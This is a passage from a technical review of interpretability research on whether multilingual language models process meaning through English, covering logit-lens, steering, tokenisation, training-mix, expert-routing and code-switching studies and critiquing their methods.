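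Wendler and colleagues' sketch does not clearly separate a lean towards English in the internal representations from one in the output vocabulary. They imagine a sphere with one axis for language, another for the concept (sweetness, in their example) and a third for everything else. English words are more likely in the middle layers because their vectors have a stronger concept component. This places the lean in the vocabulary, like the weight of 1.2 in the toy case. They attribute it to the large amount of English in training, which could have shaped the concepts, the word vectors or both.

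### Nouns and verbs against function words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger English lean. They had four models each generate 720 sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin from open-ended beginnings, rather than fill in one word. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, for instance, the lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English for *du* or *le*.

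To count such cases, the researchers collected the English words that the lens produced across the layers for each generated word. GPT-4o then rated the closest match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation), and they counted a word as "routed through English" if it scored 4 or 5. They checked 100 of these ratings by hand. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as *water* in Dutch, are ambiguous, which makes Mandarin the cleanest case:

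| Model | Main training languages | Tokens per Mandarin test word | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 3.52 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 1.47 | 41% |

The share of words routed through English falls as the number of training languages rises, and Schut and colleagues suggest that multilingual training reduces the reliance on English. They also suggest that smaller models route more words through English because they have less room for separate representations. Size can't explain the whole ranking, since Aya has the lowest share with half as many parameters as Llama. Training on a particular language also doesn't clearly reduce how often its words are routed through English. Llama routed 58% of German words through English and 51% of Dutch ones, although German is one of its main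 training languages and Dutch is not. The ranking is only suggestive, since it covers just four models that differ in many ways. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) examine the effect of the training mix more directly.

The difference between kinds of words is more informative. Nouns and verbs often went through English in all four models, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. If a model composed an English sentence and translated it, the lens should show *the* as well as *lake*. But *the* seems unlikely to help the model choose between *le* and *la*, which depends on the gender of the French noun. The concept reading predicts the difference between kinds of words because *le*, unlike *lac*, hardly expresses a concept. A defender of the translation reading could respond that models translate only content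 words, but that claim is much closer to the concept reading.

The scoring is generous. In one of the examples the researchers gave GPT-4o, the Dutch *waarop* ("on which") counts as English because the list contains "how". The lists in these examples have around a dozen words, so some matches could be accidental. Scoring each word against a list from an unrelated sentence would be one way to check. The low share for function words suggests accidental matches are not very common, at least in Aya and Llama, but it doesn't show how much of the 41% or 71% they explain.

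### What the logit lens can say about language

Both studies depend on the lens, which always outputs words. It would decode a state that holds only the concept of a flower as some language's word for it, or as noise, so it can't show that a state has no language. Its output also doesn't always show which language a state is in. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports only English against non-English tokens, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters.

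Patching shows that the lens can miss information in a state. In Llama 2 7B, Dumas and colleagues found that the last position encodes the target language of a translation prompt from about layer 12, but the lens shows mostly English words for many layers after that. A state that the lens reads as *flower* can therefore already encode Chinese as the output language, so calling the state "English" is misleading. Wendler and colleagues' token energy only partly solves this problem, because it measures how much the lens leaves out but not what that part contains. A fitted lens does not solve it either, because *Sparse Readout Prism* shows that the choice of texts used to fit the lens can change which language it reads from the same state.

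The lens's top-ranked word may not affect the model's output, because later layers can overwrite it, as *PatchLens* notes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds a related problem with the directions that researchers estimate for languages, since how much a direction stands out geometrically does not predict how much changing it affects behaviour. English words in the middle layers are a reason to test whether the model uses them, for example by steering.

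### Whether tokenisation explains the lean

Tokenisers usually keep common English words whole and split words from other languages. In the Llama 3.1 model that Schut and colleagues tested, their English test words averaged 1.39 tokens and the German ones 2.12. This difference could make the lens results lean towards English even if the underlying concepts don't. The vector for *flower* can line up with one concept, but the vector for a fragment such as "Bl" is shared by *Blume* ("flower"), *Blut* ("blood") and every other word that begins with it, so it can't line up closely with any of their concepts. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models' final outputs give a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when it is split, and that the effect grows during training. Most of those experiments used small models trained only on English.

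Wendler and colleagues' Chinese test is a good control for the splitting of words into several tokens, since every Chinese word in it is a single token, like its English counterpart. English still led in the middle layers in the translation and cloze tasks, so splitting does not fully explain its lead.

Tokenization may be part of the explanation. In the repetition task, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word or faster, while English rose first in German, French and Russian. Only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens. But in their Estonian data, only one of 99 words was a single token, and Estonian still overtook English in the middle layers during the repetition task, as Chinese did. Copying a word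 may depend less on its concept than translating it does, however the word is tokenized.

The differences in English routing between Schut and colleagues' models don't follow tokenisation either. Gemma and Aya split the Mandarin test words about equally, at 1.41 and 1.47 tokens per word, but their English routing shares are 71% and 41%. Mixtral splits the words far more, at 3.52 tokens each, and has almost the same share as Gemma. The comparison is rough because these averages cover only the test words, not everything the models wrote. Schut and colleagues list tokenisation among their limitations and used rules of thumb to compare words of different lengths.

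Even when both words are single tokens, a model trained mostly on English has had far more training on the vector for *flower* than on the one for 花, so the English vector might match the concept better. That would be a real lean towards English, but it would be in the vocabulary, as on the output reading.

### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues also tried to influence what the models wrote. They built a data set of 72 words, each with ten sentences and ten sentence openings in five languages. To steer a model towards a topic, they took the difference between its states for two sets of sentences:

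$$v_{\text{topic}} = h(\text{sentences about love}) - h(\text{sentences about hate})$$

Schut and colleagues added the topic vector together with a second vector for the output language, and counted a success if the model wrote the target word without stuttering or becoming incoherent. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even for Dutch or Mandarin output, and were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts were universal, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. They conclude that the models select these words in English.

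The result does show that later layers can use what the English vectors contain, which the lens could not establish. But the conclusion assumes that the researchers measured the direction for "love" equally well in every language. Suppose that the topic vector from language $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = c + e_\ell$$

where $c$ is a shared direction of length one and $e_\ell$ is an error, independent of the others, with squared length $s_\ell$. The cosine between $v_\ell$ and the shared direction is then about $1/\sqrt{1+s_\ell}$. If $s$ is 0.1 for English and 0.4 for Dutch, the English vector has a cosine of 0.95 with $c$ and the Dutch vector only 0.85. The English vector would steer Dutch text better than the Dutch one does, although $c$ belongs to no language. The two vectors would have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, close to the figure of about 0.8 that Schut and colleagues found between topic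 vectors from different languages. A smaller error for English is plausible, since the models have seen far more of it and split its words less.

This explanation makes a further prediction. Averaging vectors from several languages should cancel much of the error, so the average should work well even without English. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, ran a test of this kind, though not to settle the question about English. They took vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm from up to six languages and measured how often four models used the intended figure of speech when they continued a plain image caption. For each language, they compared its own vector with the average of the other languages' vectors, and with the residual that remains when one removes the average's direction $\bar v$ from the language's own vector:

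$$r = v - (v \cdot \bar v)\,\bar v$$

For English output, the share of continuations with the intended figure was:

| Model | No steering | English vector | Average of other languages | Residual of English vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.6% | 25.6% | 31.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.1% | 23.2% | 24.3% | 15.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct | 19.8% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 18.4% |

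In every model, the average of the other languages' vectors steered English text better than the English vector did, and the residual, the part specific to the English vector, had little or no useful effect. Across all six languages, the average of the others matched or beat the language's own vector in 15 of 24 cases, and the residual did worse than the full vector in all 24. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that English vectors work best because the models select meanings in English.

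The result does not cleanly confirm the error explanation either. If vectors from well-represented languages were simply more accurate, Bengali should be a poor source. But in Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for German vectors. Bengali's own vector also beat the average in all four models, so some of the error term in the toy equation is useful information about a language. Liu and colleagues also warn that their vectors may reflect genre or register as well as the figure of speech, and a tendency towards metaphor differs in kind from a topic such as love.

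The evidence that steering with English vectors works better than steering with native-language vectors comes mainly from Schut and colleagues. They cite Wu and colleagues' sentiment experiment as consistent with this finding, but its effects were too small to rank the languages. Schut and colleagues had native speakers correct the data and chose prompts meant to be equally easy to steer in every language, which addresses some of the obvious differences in quality. A better test would equalise the accuracy of the vectors, for instance by using more sentences for languages with less accurate vectors until repeated estimates agreed equally well in every language.

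Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their view with Wendler and colleagues' concept space. A model may encode a concept in several forms but use only some of them when it writes, so one study may have examined what the model encodes and the other what it uses. The difference may also come from the tasks, since a prompt with one correct next word could involve different processing from open-ended writing, where many continuations are possible. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet, but both are testable.

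### English meanings in other languages

If English shapes how models divide up meanings, its influence should also show in what they write. The English word *tie* can mean a necktie, a fastening or a drawn game, while the French *cravate* means only the necktie. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote in French that someone had used a *cravate* to pull a horse's saddle. The mistake could have arisen because the model went from the idea of a fastening to *tie* and then to *cravate*, as the translation reading holds, or because the concepts of a fastening and a necktie lie close together in the model, since English has one word for both.

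Badanin and colleagues measured how common this is. They took the 100 English words with the most meanings in the WordNet database and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages. They then asked 16 models, in the language of each translated word, to give five of its meanings. A judge model checked the answers against dictionaries. The share of meanings it rejected ranged from 20% for Apertus-70B to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 70% of the rejected meanings were in English dictionaries.

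That 70% probably overstates the influence of English. Badanin and colleagues chose words whose English counterparts have unusually many meanings, so a random guess has a fair chance of matching one. They also asked for five meanings even when a word has fewer, which forces models to guess. Rejection rates ran from 33% to 47% for Spanish but were below 25% for Italian in all but one model. Spanish is a well-represented language, so a lean towards English is unlikely to affect it more than Italian, and the researchers mention gaps in their dictionaries as one possible reason for its higher rates. They present the benchmark as a way to rank models and don't claim to know the cause of each error.

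Still, examples like *cravate* are hard to explain under the output reading. An advantage for English words at the end of the process should make a model write *tie* in a French sentence, but it doesn't explain why the model would write a proper French word with an English meaning. A control with words that are ambiguous in Chinese or Russian but not in English would show whether other languages have the same effect.

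### An English signal that arrives without content

The output reading has its own evidence, some of it from Schut and colleagues. They blended a model's states for the same question about a capital city in two languages:

$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

If each state is the sum of "Ottawa" and a language, a blend of two states keeps "Ottawa" in full and mixes only the languages. The models still answered about as accurately as in the two original languages, and they were most likely to answer in English. Schut and colleagues see this as further evidence of an English-centred space. But blending preserved the answer's content and shifted only its language towards English, as one would expect if English is just the default output language.

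*Language Defaults Before Content* separates language selection from meaning more carefully. Qian and Scherrer paired translation prompts that a model handled badly with prompts it handled well, and patched the state at the last position from the good run into the bad one. In some pairs, the good prompt asked for English and the bad one for another language. They compared patches from the same sentence with patches that could not carry its content, such as a state from an unrelated sentence or an average over many sentences. They scored the outputs against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures how many short strings of characters and words two texts share.

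In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the score rose from 8.0 at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16 when the patched state came from the same sentence, and from 7.8 to 28.5 when it came from an unrelated one. So at this stage the patch only made the model write English. From layer 17, the state from the same sentence scored higher, at 36.1 against 31.8. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, English also appeared one layer before the content, although the change was more gradual in Llama.

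If the bias towards English were a property of the concepts, it should not appear before them or operate without them. The result therefore suggests a separate bias towards English, like the one hinted at in Wendler and colleagues' map. The concepts could also be biased towards English themselves, and this could appear in the later layers.

The early signal that Qian and Scherrer call a default may simply be an instruction to write English, because the good prompts in these pairs ended with the word "English" and a colon, after five examples of translation into English. Their better argument for a default is that other languages behaved differently. Patches from prompts that asked for English changed the language in 68–94% of cases, mostly from layers 15–17. When the good prompt asked for a language other than English, the change mostly came at layers 22–24 and was less reliable, at 44% for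 Chinese instead of Khmer and 12% for Swedish instead of Norwegian Nynorsk. This difference is not purely about English, though, because other well-resourced languages in Latin script also belong to the early group. A more direct test would take the patch from prompts that name no language and see whether it still turns the output English.

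## Tests of the English hypothesis on models trained with other language mixes

Llama 2's training text was about 90% English, which may explain its bias towards English. If so, a model trained mostly on Japanese should be biased towards Japanese, and one trained on an even mix should have a weaker bias, or a bias towards several languages. If the bias instead comes from something about English itself, such as how cleanly tokenisers split it, or from the logit lens, changing the mix should make little difference.

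If the language the lens shows shifted with the training data, that would not decide between the translation, concept and output readings, because training data could produce any of them. In the toy case, more training on French might raise the weight of *grand* on "large" from 1 to 1.3, above the 1.2 of *big*. The lens would then show French even though the state is the same.

### Models that specialise in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic

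In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 and to eight other models, two for each of four languages. One model in each pair started out English-centred and was then trained further, mostly or only on the pair's language. The other was trained on both English and that language from the start.

| Language | Continued from an English-centred model | Mix in the continued training | Trained from scratch | Mix |
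|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow 13B | 10% English, 90% Japanese | LLM-jp-3 13B | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2 13B | 100% Chinese | Baichuan2 13B | mainly English and Chinese, shares undisclosed |
| French | Claire-Mistral 7B | 100% French | Lucie 7B | 33.3% English, 32.1% French |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic 7B | 25% English, 75% Arabic | Jais 6.7B | 59.0% English, 29.4% Arabic |

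The researchers chose 166 words written with different characters in Chinese and Japanese, and reused the cloze and translation tasks from the Llama 2 study. Many of the words take several tokens, so the researchers fed in each answer one token at a time and multiplied the lens's probabilities for those tokens.

In the cloze tasks, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the English answer, as before. The models trained from scratch favoured the answer in their specialised language from the early layers on and gave English little probability. Lucie sometimes favoured English, probably because some English test words are also French words. In most of the continued models, the specialised language appeared in the early layers, but English was still more probable overall.

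The lean towards English depends on the training data, but it isn't proportional to the share of English in the latest training stage. Three of the four models with continued training had 10% English or less in their second stage, yet most of the four still leaned towards English, so the first stage seems to have a lasting effect. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic and still leaned towards Arabic in Arabic tasks, so a language apparently doesn't need to make up most of the training text to be the dominant one in the middle layers.

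The translation results fit less well with a fixed English pivot. When Llama 2 translates the French *préparation* into Chinese, the lens shows a piece of the English word before the Chinese 准备. In LLM-jp-3, it shows the Japanese 準備 instead. In general, a source language similar to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese in earlier layers, and a similar target language raised it in later ones. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, the first version of this work, found a similar pattern in an older LLM-jp model trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Japanese was much more probable than English when the output was Chinese, but English was more probable when the output was French. Swallow was an exception, since in translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable when the output was French.

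LLM-jp may not be translating through Japanese, though. Japanese 準備 and Chinese 准备 have the same meaning and related characters, so their output vectors may lie close together. An intermediate state approaching one vector would then also score highly for the other word.

The models' vocabularies also differ in size. Llama 2's has 32,000 tokens, Swallow's has 43,176 and the older LLM-jp's has 96,867. A larger vocabulary probably splits Japanese words into fewer pieces. The method multiplies the probabilities of a word's pieces, so a word of three pieces at 0.8 each scores 0.51. Some of the shift towards Japanese could therefore come from the difference in vocabulary.

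Zhong and colleagues also asked 49 questions about "our country", such as what its official language is. When the question was in Japanese, Llama 2 answered "English", while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favoured "Japanese". When the questions were in English, all three leaned towards answers about the United States. This bias in content could arise without any internal English, because a model trained mostly on American text may associate "our country" with the United States.

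### Aya 23 and related languages

Aya 23 covers 23 languages, so it is a better test of what happens when one or two languages don't dominate training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compares its 8B version with Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text was about 8% multilingual, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B. The models translated single words in 54 tasks covering 13 languages. For each task, the study added up the lens's probability for each language across the layers.

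Aya's totals differed significantly from Llama's for eight of the 13 languages. For example, when Aya translated from English into Chinese, Japanese words appeared in layers 20–27. Llama showed mainly English until the final layers, and in Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led in most layers even though the source word was English. But English was the most probable language in Aya's middle layers. Cohere has not published Aya's training corpus, so it is unclear whether English led because it made up a larger share of the data or for some other reason.

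The output language also affected the totals more than the input language did. Making a language the target changed its probability significantly for 12 of the 13 languages, while making it the source did so for only seven. This would be expected if the lens mostly shows neighbours of the word the model is about to write, which would also explain why Japanese appears before the model outputs Chinese.

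### Changing only the mix

Aya and Llama differ in much more than their languages. Harrasse and colleagues removed most of these differences by training four small models of the same design, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The training data was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained the tokeniser on equal amounts of all five languages. They then fitted cross-layer transcoders and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages. The most widely shared features were in the middle layers for every mix, as in the model trained without English.

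A headline result is that the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rises from 77% when 20% of the training data is English to 84% when 90% is. This is not yet good evidence that the lean toward English grows with the share of English data, because the published definition of a language's features can't produce these figures. It counts a frequently active feature as French if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French, and as English if at least half are English. A feature could meet both conditions only if the sequences were exactly half French and half English, so the overlap should be close to zero. The researchers must have counted something else, but it is not clear what.

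In the model trained on 90% English, each other language made up only 2.5% of the training text, and the model failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic. Its circuit graph for the Arabic prompt lacked a group of features for men and women that the graphs for most other languages had. In the model trained on 50% English and 12.5% Arabic, the Arabic graph had this group. When the researchers added the missing features to the Arabic run of the 90% model, it gave the right answer. So the model had the shared concept, but it was trained on too little Arabic text to connect the language to it.

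Even in the 20% model, where languages had equal shares of the training data, features for the right answer were more active in English than in other languages. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of this to tokenisation. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53, and the more a language's words were split, the more weakly they activated the relevant features (a correlation of −0.82). So English may have an advantage beyond its share of the data because its words are split into fewer tokens. The dominant language also had fewer features that were active on most of its text, which fits the idea that English is the default output.

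These models are tiny by current standards, and the comparison covers one training run per mix. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the share of English in the training text of larger models, with 1.1 billion parameters, but measured only performance. With a fixed amount of training text, raising English to half or more made the models worse at predicting text in other languages, though their scores on benchmarks in those languages held up. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the mix has changed a model.

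Training data can also shape the concepts themselves. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one other language, using the same architecture, tokeniser, training recipe and data source. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language changed how the model arranged English concepts relative to each other, by more than two English-only runs differed from each other. The same English concept could move towards opposite ends of a semantic contrast, depending on the second language. Here other languages influence English concepts, whereas the concept reading needs English to be the influence. If a second language can have this effect, a dominant one presumably can too.

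### Larger models and the language of the prompt

The lean may also depend on size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) and Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 32B). One of their three benchmarks covers 122 languages. At every fourth layer they used the lens to compare the probability of the answer choices in the prompt's language with that of their English translations:

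$$\log \frac{p(\text{choices in the prompt's language})}{p(\text{choices in English})}$$

In Gemma 2B and 9B and Qwen 3B, this ratio fell below zero in the middle layers, so English led. In Gemma 27B, the prompt's language led from layer 22 on, and Qwen 7B and 32B showed a similar trend. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models work more in the prompt's language and have the capacity to store knowledge separately for each language.

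The prompts may partly explain this result. They list the answer choices in the prompt's language, but not the English translations, and the model only has to reply with a letter. The Llama 2 study also found less of a detour through English when the model repeated a word from the prompt than when it translated one. Larger models may simply keep the listed wording more available.

Some support comes from a method that doesn't use the lens. Lim and colleagues projected the states for 50 translated questions onto the directions in which the states varied most. In Gemma 9B, the languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In Gemma 27B, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters. Projecting onto a few directions can exaggerate such clusters, because it shows whatever varies most and hides any smaller shared part.

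Llama 2 leaned toward English even at 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove the lean. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which seems to contradict Lim and colleagues. The two results are compatible if larger models share more features for meaning and also represent the language itself more strongly. Feature overlap measures the sharing, while the logit lens responds to both.

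Models were usually less accurate when they worked away from English, as the lens showed when its English answers were compared with those in the prompt's language. Adding the average difference between English states and those of the prompt's language improved Gemma 2B's accuracy. The improvement was largest at two to three times that difference, and larger models benefited less. The researchers steered only towards or away from English, so another well-represented language might have worked as well.

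### A test that found no dominant language

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, avoided the output vocabulary altogether. They ran 100 translated sentences in each of nine languages through mGPT and BLOOM, two models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. At each layer they fitted a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a shape, to the states from each language. The dominance of a language $T$ is the average probability that a state from another language belongs to $T$'s cloud:

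$$D(T) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|-1} \sum_{L \neq T} \frac{1}{n_L} \sum_{j=1}^{n_L} P(T \mid h_j^L)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of nine languages and $h_j^L$ is the state for word $j$ of the $n_L$ words in language $L$. If models turn French text into something like English, French states should often fall within the cloud of English states.

Dominance was close to zero in the outer layers and around 0.1 in the middle ones, and English was no more dominant than French, Spanish or Portuguese. In mGPT's middle layers, the method assigned 4.6% of French words to English and 17.9% to Hindi. The French and English words most firmly in each other's clouds were largely function words and cognates such as *decade* and *décennie*. Shani and Basirat conclude that shared and language-specific representations explain the models better than translation into a dominant language.

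With nine languages, a method that could not tell them apart would give each one a dominance score of 1/9, or 0.11. Scores of about 0.1 could therefore mean that the states are nearly language-free or that the method is poor. The method could distinguish the languages to some extent, as it assigned 41–93% of each language's words correctly. But Hindi came out as the most dominant trained language, which is unexpected given its share of the data. The researchers suggest its script, punctuation or tokenisation as possible causes. If these factors can make Hindi look dominant, they could also hide a modest effect of English.

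About 30% of BLOOM's training text was English, and mGPT learned 61 languages, with Russian prominent alongside English. If a model's lean toward English comes from its training data, neither model should lean as strongly as Llama 2. Shani and Basirat's result is good evidence that not all multilingual models have a dominant language, but not that Llama 2 lacks one.

### Whether these tests measure the same thing

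Shani and Basirat test whether French text produces states like those of English text, whereas the lens measures whether a state favours English words. Suppose that French and English text both lead to a state close to (3, 0) in the toy case. The lens shows *big* for both, but neither cloud dominates the other, since the states differ only slightly and in ways still specific to each language. The same would be true if both states leaned equally towards *big*. A lack of dominance therefore counts against the translation reading, under which French states should become English-like, but not against the concept and output readings.

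Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, checked this directly by applying several methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The methods included the logit lens, the tuned lens, and fitting a Gaussian to each language, much as Shani and Basirat did. For open-ended questions, they had the model write short continuations from a middle layer and automatically identified the language of each continuation.

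The plain lens gave English much more probability than the Gaussian method did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, perhaps because of its fitted correction. A researcher studying Llama 3.1 could therefore conclude that it works in English or in the prompt's language, depending on whether they used only the plain lens or only the Gaussian method.

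The training mix still made a difference when the method stayed the same. In word translation between languages other than English, the plain lens showed English as a strong competitor in Llama 2 7B, a weaker one in Aya 23 8B and the weakest in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. This agrees with the work on Japanese models and Aya. The studies therefore seem to conflict because they used different models and because their methods detect different things.

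### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models offer evidence that needs neither output words nor fitted clouds. Instead of one MLP per layer, these models have many, called experts, and a router at each layer sends each token to a few of them. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, recorded the routing of translated sentences in English and 12 other languages, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. They averaged the router's probabilities $p_{i,t}$ over the $n_i$ tokens of each sentence, then measured how far each translation's average was from the English one:

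$$q_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} p_{i,t}, \qquad \mathrm{Div} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\left(q_i^{\text{English}}, q_i^{\text{other}}\right)$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If an English sentence uses experts A and B equally and its translation uses A and C equally, the divergence is 0.5 bits. (The researchers also corrected for the fact that routing becomes more concentrated in later layers.)

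Divergence from English routing was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained almost only on English, just a few well-resourced languages such as French and Chinese showed this pattern. Reading comprehension was also better in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to English, with correlations between divergence and accuracy of −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS.

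The plots looked very similar when Bandarkar and colleagues measured the distance from French or Chinese instead of English, so they are weak evidence of a lean towards English. The trends were slightly weaker, which they attribute to an English-centred shared space. If they are right, the lean is in the model's internal states, as on the concept reading, because routers act on those states and not on output words. However, slightly noisier routing for French or Chinese text could also weaken the trends.

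They also changed the routing. Using English texts, they found middle-layer experts that were unusually active on mathematics or medicine, and boosted them while the model answered questions in other languages. Average accuracy on school mathematics in ten languages rose from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS, from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3 and from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi. Boosting experts outside the middle layers only hurt performance. The gains are evidence that English shares mathematics experts with other languages, such as Swahili, but they don't show that English has a special role, because there was no comparison with experts found from Chinese texts.

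*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that routing follows language families. Languages with plenty of training data relied on shared experts, while those with little relied more on their own experts and still performed worse. Steering a language's routing towards the experts of a dominant language helped most when the two languages were related. The shared space may therefore be centred on a group of well-represented languages, with English the largest member.

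### Questions that mix two languages

If a model pulls everything towards English, a question in a mixture of English and Korean should end up closer to its English version than to its Korean one. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with 955 English questions paired with nine other languages. Each question also had two mixed versions. One keeps English grammar and inserts foreign words, as in "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", where the Korean is the title of *Pride and Prejudice*. The other puts the English title into a Korean sentence. Their measure, Anchor Bias, compares the mixed question with the two unmixed ones:

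$$\mathrm{AB} = \cos(r_{\text{mixed}}, r_{\text{English}}) - \cos(r_{\text{mixed}}, r_{\text{other}})$$

Each $r$ is the average state over the question's tokens. A positive value means the mixed question is closer to English. The researchers rescaled the similarities using those between unrelated questions and averaged the result over the upper half of the layers.

Across ten models, the average was +0.246 with English grammar and −0.320 with the other language's grammar. Part of this difference comes from the words, because 59% of the tokens were English in the first version and 40% in the second. A clear difference remained in the two models for which Park and colleagues compared only balanced questions. But when only the word order changed, the language of the words determined which side the state was on, and grammar affected only how far to that side it was.

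English was replaced with other languages in Aya-Expanse-8B to test whether it was special. The gap between the two versions was 0.70 with Spanish, compared with 0.52 with English and 0.28–0.36 with Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Chinese. So the state follows the language of the frame.

This is evidence against a general conversion into English in the upper layers. It is weak evidence for or against a milder lean towards English, because an equal shift of the mixed, English and Korean states towards English words would have little effect on the difference between the two similarities. Models also use the upper layers to prepare words in a particular language, so a lean in the middle layers could have faded by then.

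### Which reading each result favours

Together, the results are consistent with a lean that comes mainly from training data and partly from tokenisation. They are evidence against the translation reading as a general account of multilingual models, but most of the methods can't distinguish the concept reading from the output reading.

| Study | Models | Training mix | Method | Finding | Reading favoured |
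|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 2 and eight specialised models | mostly English, or English with one other main language | logit lens | internal language follows the training history and the task | concept or output, with no fixed English pivot |
| *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* | Aya 23, Llama 3.1, Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 23 languages; mostly English; English then Chinese | logit lens | related languages appear in Aya, but English stays strongest | concept or output |
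| Harrasse and colleagues | small models of one design | 0–90% English | cross-layer transcoders | shared middle layers at every mix; English needs fewer language features | output |
| *Double Trouble* | matched pairs of models | English alone or with one other language | arrangement of English concepts | the second language changes the concepts | concept, though not only for English |
| Lim and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 | mainly English | logit lens on answer choices | small models favour English, larger ones the prompt's language | any for small models; none clearly for larger ones |
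| Shani and Basirat | mGPT, BLOOM | 61 and 46 languages | Gaussian clouds | no language dominates | concept or output, if there is a lean at all |
| Bayazit and colleagues | up to 12 models | English-centred to highly multilingual | lenses and Gaussian clouds on the same states | the plain lens shows more English than the clouds do | concept or output |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | four mixture-of-experts models | mainly English | expert routing | languages share middle-layer experts, with English slightly more central | concept, weakly |
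| Park and colleagues | ten models | varied | Anchor Bias | mixed questions follow their main language | concept or output, if there is a lean at all |

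## The language of written reasoning and of hidden reasoning

Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out their working before they answer. Given a maths problem in French, such a model may produce several pages of steps, called a reasoning trace, and then a short answer. The trace is ordinary output, so anyone can see which language it is in. The computation that picks each token of the trace is hidden, and researchers have to study it with tools such as the logit lens. The trace and the computation affect each other, because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one. But the language of the trace does not establish whether the hidden computation leans towards English.

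### Similar middle layers, different written languages

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compares two models with 8 billion parameters each. Swallow is a version of Qwen3 trained further on Japanese and on reasoning in English. CAT-Thinking is Swallow after more training that rewarded reasoning in Japanese. On English science questions, Swallow never reasoned in Japanese and CAT-Thinking always did.

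The study applied the logit lens at the first token of the trace and scored each layer from 0 to 1 on its preference for non-English tokens. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.10 in the middle layers on any of four test sets, but by 0.34 to 0.57 in the last six layers. So models with similar middle layers can write their reasoning in different languages. The lens also showed many Chinese tokens in Swallow and the original Qwen3, although both went on to write in English, so a trace written in English does not prove that the model works in English internally.

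The first token is a poor place to look for reasoning, though, because CAT-Thinking began 99.6% of its traces on the science questions with a stock sentence about whether it was allowed to solve the problem. The lens may therefore show how the model prepares this sentence and little about how it works on the question.

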